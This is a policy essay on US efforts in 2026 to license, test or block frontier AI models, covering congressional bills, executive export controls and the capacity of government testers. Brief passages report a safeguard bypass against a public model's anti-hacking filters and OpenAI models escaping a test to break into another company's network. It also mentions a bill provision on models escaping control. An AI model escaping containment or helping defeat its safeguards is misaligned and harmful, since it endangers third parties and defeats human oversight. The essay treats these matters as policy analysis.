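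That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made a more careful case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worried that a model might have dangerous abilities nobody expected, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that developers would struggle to prevent misuse of a widely available model, and that copies could spread quickly. They doubted that companies could regulate themselves adequately, and considered both a regulator that punishes violations and a license. They thought a license would be justified only for the riskiest AI work, where large-scale harm was a real possibility and other regulation looked inadequate, and that requiring one for the models of 2023 might be excessive.

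The paper suggested licensing the release of a model and "potentially the development". A license to release a model would work much like a drug approval, since officials would have a finished product to test. But thieves could steal a model before its release, and a company could use it internally without releasing it. A license to develop a model would cover those risks, but officials would have to judge the company's plans and security before the model existed, much as the NRC judges a reactor before construction. The paper left open how dangerous a model's abilities must be for it to count as a frontier model, and acknowledged that its definition was not precise enough for a law.

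The same month, Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which would have required the largest online platforms to get a license from a new commission. The commission could have revoked a license for repeated and serious lawbreaking. The requirement depended on a company's size, and the bill had no test for how dangerous a model could be, so a small laboratory with a dangerous model would not have needed a license.

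In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", according to Inside Privacy (2023). The body could audit applicants and would require them to have programs for managing risks, testing models before release and reporting accidents. The framework did not say what test results should lead the body to refuse a license. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, responded that officials would have to define safety and harm before they could properly license anyone.

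### Objections to licensing AI

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, objected that the biggest AI companies would capture a licensing agency and use it to keep competitors out. It had some reason to suspect this, since Altman ran one of those companies and several of Anderljung's coauthors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Licensing can favor big companies even if they don't capture the agency. If an application costs $20 million, it adds 0.2 percent to a $10 billion budget but 20 percent to a $100 million one. Legislators can exempt small companies, as Altman recommended, but the exemption would also cover a small company with a dangerous model.

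Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, argued that licensing would stifle innovation. The history of drug approval gives this argument some support, and delay could cost AI developers a larger share of their sales than it costs drug makers. A one-year review of a drug that would otherwise sell for 12 years takes up about 8 percent of its time on the market, while a two-month review of a model that would otherwise be replaced after eight months takes up 25 percent. But if models change that fast, the public also has little time to learn a model's flaws from experience before the next one arrives.

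A licensing law must also specify which models need a license. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computing power, which is easy to measure and known before anyone tests the model. But developers keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount halves every year, then in two years a developer could match a model just above today's threshold with a quarter of the computing power, and would not need a license.

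Neel Guha and colleagues argued in the law review article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that remedies such as licensing may not match the problems they are meant to solve. For example, licensing the most powerful models does nothing about an employer who screens applicants with a crude program that discriminates. Later bills mostly avoid this problem by covering only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. This makes a license a better remedy but a narrower kind of approval. A model could pass every test and still put many people out of work, and its license would not mean that the public had accepted those job losses.

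### From licenses to tests

After 2023, legislators became more cautious about licensing. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market. A company that released a model without taking part in the program would owe at least $1 million a day. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and the program would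 end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The senators no longer proposed a license that the department could refuse because of bad results.

OpenAI changed its position too. It openly advocated licensing in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that the most capable models be evaluated before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would test a model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

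OpenAI's proposal gives officials less power than the FDA had in 1938, because CAISI could not stop a release even if it found a serious danger beforehand. The company writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules for AI, yet it would leave the most important decision about each model to the developer. OpenAI can reply that the government should first build a competent testing body and add powers later, and its proposal calls for giving CAISI new responsibilities gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the proposal relies on liability to enforce the other duties but addresses liability only as a single principle.

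OpenAI's change of position is hard to explain with the simplest version of the capture argument, that an established company will want licensing to keep out rivals. But by 2026 OpenAI also had more to lose from a license that could stop its own next model. It did not oppose all regulation, and on September 9 it urged congressional offices to "act now" on safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

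### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed on July 23. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

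The July text would license auditors rather than models. A developer could release a model without permission, but would have duties that grow with its size. Each row of the table adds to the duties in the row above.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report by the time it releases a model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
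| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A company that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion in three years would not need a verifier, however dangerous its models were. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

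The verifiers would be private companies, which the bill calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). They would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is more specific than "adequate protection" because it sets out what the verifier must compare.

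It can also permit very large risks. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits, but sees a 1% chance that it will help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. Federal agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $13 million, so the expected 10,000 deaths count as $130 billion in harm, and the model passes. If all the victims were American, the average American would face a risk of death of about 1 in 34,000. That is nearly 60 times the yearly risk of prompt death that the NRC's safety goals allow for people living near a reactor, and the NRC doesn't raise its limit when the electricity is more valuable.

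Another verifier could reject the same model by giving extra weight to disasters or refusing to price lives this way. The bill does not specify a method, so each verifier would propose its own and the Under Secretary would decide whether it was adequate. The comparison also leaves out who gains and who loses. People who never use a model could die in the pandemic while its owners and customers get most of the benefits.

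A developer that failed this test would not automatically have to stop. It would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the problems, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The July text requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but does not itself make passing the test a condition of release. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking power "narrow", though these rules could determine whether the test has any force.

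### The emergency power

The government could stop a model only through an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute to the harm by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. "Imminent" means present or impending. The bill doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so the Secretary would decide whether a 1 percent chance is "material".

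The power that the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary resembles the power to suspend a drug for an imminent hazard. It would cover models already in use, where regulators have often been too slow. But a license applicant has to show that a product is safe, while under the Act the Secretary would have to show that a model is dangerous. NRC staff delayed closing the Davis-Besse reactor partly because they demanded proof of danger, and the Act would write a similar demand into law.

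The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, without warning if the danger was too urgent. The company could ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

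Only a federal court in Washington, D.C., could review the order, under the usual test of whether it was arbitrary. Apart from constitutional claims, a company could not go to court until the order was final. If a provisional order lapsed without a final one, a court might never consider whether the provisional order was justified. People who feared a model would have even less recourse. They could report an incident, but the Under Secretary would not have to review a report unless it came from a developer. The bill would not let them request a hearing on an order, and courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to act.

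The Secretary would have to send each order and the reasons for it to four congressional committees within three days. Congress would also get regular reports, including one on whether the verifiers were independent. Members could cancel an order only by passing a law, but they would learn about it while it was still in effect.

The bill would also bar the president and every federal agency from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the emergency procedure. By 2026 the executive branch was already clearing models without a licensing statute. Under the July text, a company could have sued to stop any restriction imposed on this ground outside that procedure.

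### The Senate talks and the bills of late 2026

In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it deemed unsafe. The bill would also impose a duty of care on companies, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn had proposed a duty of care for AI developers in a draft bill (Roll Call, *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape*, 2026).

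A company could challenge a block in federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who would test the models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test for cyber, biological and nuclear dangers. On September 16, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen sent a letter asking the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

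Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled by September 29, when Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published her own principles, which included federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

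Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous abilities throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of those abilities. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

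Two more proposals appeared around the start of December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline of AI safety legislation on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that both proposals, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. They describe FRONTIER as the least prescriptive of the three. Only MONITOR would create a full licensing system, requiring government approval before a model is released.

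Schiff's bill is the closest to what Altman asked for in 2023, but it would put the regulator in a department whose secretary the president can fire. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent body, though since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress would probably have trouble protecting the heads of such a body from removal.

The proposals' treatment of state laws also changed. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. Its main targets were laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its limits on state laws made it worse than nothing. By December, none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws. Voters who thought the federal standard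 too weak could then turn to their state legislature, although a company may find it hard to keep a model out of one state.

Any bill that Congress has not passed when its two-year term ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In early December, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and the Senate negotiators had not announced a deal.

### Which proposals decide how much risk to accept

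The table compares the July FRONTIER Act, the Senate negotiators' terms and the Sanders-Casar summary with OpenAI's blueprint.

| | FRONTIER Act | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Sanders and Casar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, for emergency orders | The federal government, with powers still under discussion | A cabinet-level agency | The developer |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; orders require an imminent catastrophic risk | The government may block models it deems unsafe | Superintelligence banned; the agency writes rules for other advanced AI | None for release |
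| Stage covered | Development, release and internal use | Release | Development and release | Evaluation before public release |
| Who tests | Developers, with private verifiers assessing the largest | In dispute | The agency monitors models | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies |
| Court review | Final orders, in one federal court | A company can challenge a block | Not covered in the summary | No blocking order to review |
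| What Congress keeps | Copies of orders and regular reports | Not settled | The ban, which only a new law could lift | Information for future laws |

Sanders and Casar come closest to setting the acceptable level of risk in the statute. Their ban on superintelligence, like the Delaney Clause on food additives, would set the tolerated amount of one hazard at zero. But they define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". AI models already match people at many tasks, so whoever decided how broad the range must be could ban most of the industry's products or almost none. The agency would write the rules for AI that falls short of the definition.

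The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill offers a different response to critics of delegation, which is to gather test results first and have Congress decide later what to do about them. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a smaller bill, takes a similar approach. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Neither bill would let an agency decide how much danger is acceptable, but developers would keep making that decision themselves until Congress acted on the results.

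Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would choose which disasters count and require that benefits outweigh risks, but private verifiers, the Under Secretary and the Secretary of Commerce would decide how to weigh the two. The Senate negotiators' word "unsafe" would leave even more to officials unless the negotiators defined it. A requirement of approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, gives officials the final say over each model, but only a specific approval standard can set how safe a model must be.

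Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks and add a limit on risk. For instance, it could forbid the release of any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, whatever its benefits. Members would then have voted on a level of risk, and voters could ask them to defend it. But officials could enforce such a limit only if someone could estimate the chance reasonably well, which nobody could do for a reactor in 1954.

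## Executive clearance of frontier AI models without a licensing statute

While Congress debated these bills, the executive branch began deciding who could use particular models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control law to cut off access to two of them, and officials asked another developer to hold back a third. Congress had never voted to require a license to release an AI model, so the officials had no approval standard to apply.

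### From a voluntary review to an order

In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Some officials talked about creating an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight in May because of concerns about the policy, then signed a similar one less than two weeks later, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

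Trump's order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, and they can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

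On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut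 off both models for everyone.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for this.

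The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on June 30. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing them. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

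Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House decided to show the final version only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). Officials also told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

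On September 29, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

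### What an "is-informed" letter can do

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The department usually publishes its rules, but it can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. The department has often sent chip companies such letters about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the June 12 letter covered every foreign national in the world.

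Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation under that statute, which allows a license requirement when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

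In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible. He explains that the law covers intangible technology, which clearly includes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. The law also covers information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the government's case that export controls are meant for technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models.

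Anthropic's customers never receive the model's weights. They send questions over the internet and get answers. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it. The government could reply that a foreign rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. An engineer can do that with enough effort, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States the running version as an export.

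The provision on military intelligence is an even worse fit, because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick restricted all foreigners, including Canadians and Kenyans. The government had a fair argument for controlling specific dangerous answers, but a much weaker one for requiring a license for all foreign use.

### Whether a court could have stopped it

Because Congress exempted export controls from most court review, a company can't argue that an order was arbitrary, but it can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. Even then, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* allows the government to show classified evidence to the judge but not to the company.

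Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Since *Loper Bright*, judges would have reason to decide for themselves what "export" means. But the department lifted the controls a week later, so it can argue that the case is moot. Anthropic had the most at stake and chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. If they negotiate too, the government could use the same power repeatedly without a court ruling on it.

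Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what a judge can do under ordinary review. In February and March, the administration designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation, and the government then had to hand over the documents behind its decision. Lin wrote of them, "The record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She ruled for Anthropic in August, although a narrower case was still pending in another court (Fortune, 2026). Similar review of the June 12 letter would have required Commerce to show what it knew about Fable that day.

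### The government's case

Fable had been public for three days when Lutnick wrote, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. If the danger was serious, a public rulemaking of several months would have come too late. Publishing a working method for bypassing the safeguards would also have given it to attackers.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown officials how to get "operability of a cyber weapon" out of Fable. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls when the company refused. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order followed "our evaluation of the risks". Also in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into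 another company's network. Five Democratic senators who criticized the administration's methods cited this incident as a reason the government could not be passive.

Anthropic disagreed about the danger, reporting that at least eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, shutting off Fable took little from attackers but deprived defenders of a useful tool. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

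The government withheld much more than it needed to keep secret. Officials had good reason to hide the technique and the questions on their classified test, but attackers would learn little from knowing who clears a model, what standards it must meet and how a company can appeal. The NRC keeps the details of reactors' security plans secret but publishes the rules those plans have to meet.

### Is it licensing?

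Critics call this de facto licensing, meaning that companies wait for official clearance although no statute requires a license. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the order, the export controls and the request to OpenAI together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The center assumes the worst about Trump's motives but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

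Companies have good reason to wait for government approval even if nobody threatens them. OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited preview and the reported approval, while Anthropic's models were under export controls for 18 days. A shutdown probably costs more per day than a delayed launch, because customers already depend on the model. If it costs ten times as much, an 18-day shutdown is as bad as 180 days of delay. Waiting 12 days is then worthwhile if refusing would raise the chance of such a shutdown by more than about 7 percentage points. When a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward, he answered that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

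The table compares the June 12 letter and the voluntary framework with the six parts of a licensing statute.

| Part | June 12 letter | Voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No foreign national may use the two models without a license | None |
| Approval standard | None stated | A classified threshold for which models are covered; no public test for release |
| Deciding body | The Secretary of Commerce | The NSA director decides which models are covered; nobody has formal power to approve a release |
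| Procedure | A private letter, followed by negotiations | Government access for up to 30 days |
| Appeal | No ordinary court review | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |
| Power to revoke | The Secretary could try to restore the controls with another letter | No approval to revoke |

The framework has almost none of the features of a license, so the claim of de facto licensing depends on companies fearing another letter. The public evidence of that fear is two companies' experience over about four weeks. OpenAI called its limited preview a "short-term step", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part. A better test would be whether officials respond when a developer releases a covered model without a review. If they did nothing, the framework would be voluntary. But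 outsiders can't easily apply this test, because they don't know which models are covered.

### Who outside the executive branch had a say

This practice has a weak claim to democratic approval if a license is supposed to carry out the legislature's decision. Congress voted in 2018 to control exports, not to make Americans wait for permission to use an American AI model. In a letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires for identifying emerging technology. Kessler later said that is-informed letters, unlike license decisions, don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The administration's best reply is that export controls are close to foreign affairs, where even Justice Gorsuch would let Congress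 give officials wide discretion. That reply doesn't cover the request to OpenAI, which kept GPT-5.6 from most Americans too. The German judges in the Kalkar case would have required parliament to decide whether such models need a license.

The practice is no better at giving public reasons. When the FDA changed its grounds for approving aducanumab, neurologists could read the new grounds and attack them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick publicly explained that Fable was restored because the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. "Alignment" could mean that the model resists hackers, or something much broader. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft framework, but the public had no chance to. In September, progressive groups joined free-market ones such as the R Street Institute in asking Trump to publish it. Their letter,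 from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), warned that sharing the framework only with the biggest companies could lead to capture and put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

The House members wrote within six days of the order, and members of both parties questioned Kessler at a budget hearing in July. In an August letter, the five senators asked for the standards, the legal authority and the appeal process, and called for a statute (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). This was fire-alarm oversight as McCubbins and Schwartz described it, but it didn't change the outcome. Anthropic and the Commerce Department had settled the matter privately before the hearing. Congress does have some leverage, because Kessler's bureau wants its enforcement budget raised from $122 million to $301 million, and members could attach conditions to the money.

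### What a presidential election can supply

Without a statute, public reasons or ordinary court review, the practice gets its democratic authority mainly from Trump's election. That authority has some value. Trump signed both the June order and the September accord, so voters know whose policy this is, which was Kagan's main condition for presidential control. An elected president can also act much faster than Congress.

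But voters in 2024 did not choose this policy. Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's AI order, which he said hindered innovation. To hold his party responsible for the new policy at the next election, voters would need to know which models officials held back and why, and whether the models they cleared were dangerous.

An election also does not protect a company the president dislikes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, even though the company had a deal with the Pentagon. Favoritism may explain why Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, or the reason may only be that Fable was already public and Anthropic had refused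 to withdraw it. A published standard would make it easier to tell. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but the list of trusted partners is secret, so the public might never find out.

A president can reasonably claim the right to act first in an emergency and ask Congress afterwards. That could justify the June 12 order, if the danger was what Sacks described. It is a much weaker justification for the framework, which officials had two months to write and intended for models that did not yet exist.

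## Whether a government agency could judge frontier AI models

The government's AI testers had little influence on the decisions of June 2026. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before Lutnick's letter. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's results mattered less than a struggle among the president's advisers. If Congress gave an agency the power to license models, the usual justification would be that its officials know more than legislators do. To have that expertise, the agency would need people who understand frontier models, access to what the companies know, and tests that predict how a model will behave in use.

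### Staff, money and pay

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A federal technology fund is also lending it $10 million over two years, bringing this year's total to about $15 million. CAISI's British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, Transformer reports. UK AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff.

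| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million | Less than a third of AISI's | Ordinary federal ceiling, just under $200,000 |
| UK AISI | Nearly $90 million | More than 100 technical staff | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders |
| NRC | About $1 billion | More than 2,000 | Close to the federal scale, with exceptions for some specialists |
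| FDA | About $7 billion | More than 10,000 | Federal scale, with more for some doctors and scientists |

The FDA also regulates food and tobacco, and the NRC also inspects operating plants, so an AI agency with a handful of applicants could be much smaller. But if CAISI spent its entire $15 million budget on reviewing ten models a year, it would have only $1.5 million for each. At the NRC's rate of about $300 an hour, that would pay for 5,000 hours of work, or two and a half people for a year, with nothing left for computing power. IFP, a think tank, argues that the budget is too small even for CAISI's current tasks.

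AI companies offer some researchers packages worth millions of dollars. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of AISI's staff turned down such offers for what some of them call a government "tour of duty". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit people this way. Short tours bring in current knowledge, but a licensing agency also needs people who remember the last application. A reviewer who plans to return to industry also has a reason not to offend it. Conflict-of-interest rules can be expensive for recruits. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI in 2023, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of that year and could soon be worth $900 billion.

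More money wouldn't protect CAISI from the White House. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The office of Republican Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports of that order. Chris Fall, who took over CAISI, and Paul Christiano, who led its work on AI safety, have since left.

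A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to provide it. The draft that he and Lori Trahan published in June would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and let CAISI pay technical experts above the federal pay scale.

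Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, left all of this out. Critics object that it barely creates the office that would carry it out. A single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The bill authorizes no money for the office, gives it no special power to hire, and lets it charge only limited fees. Yet the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for developers' safety frameworks and for the private verifiers within 180 days. The sponsors could easily add the missing sections, but as written the bill delegates difficult judgments to an office that might have no one qualified to make them.

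### What outsiders get to see

Government testers currently depend on voluntary agreements that let them test a company's model before or soon after its announcement. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos in April, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. But companies don't give AISI information about how they train their top models.

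Testing a finished model from outside can leave its abilities uncertain. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

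Testers may also never see a company's most capable model. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. In the same document, it admitted a failure in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. Someone testing the public version of the model would have found the filters working. The FDA deals with the same problem by inspecting drug factories as well as reading trial results.

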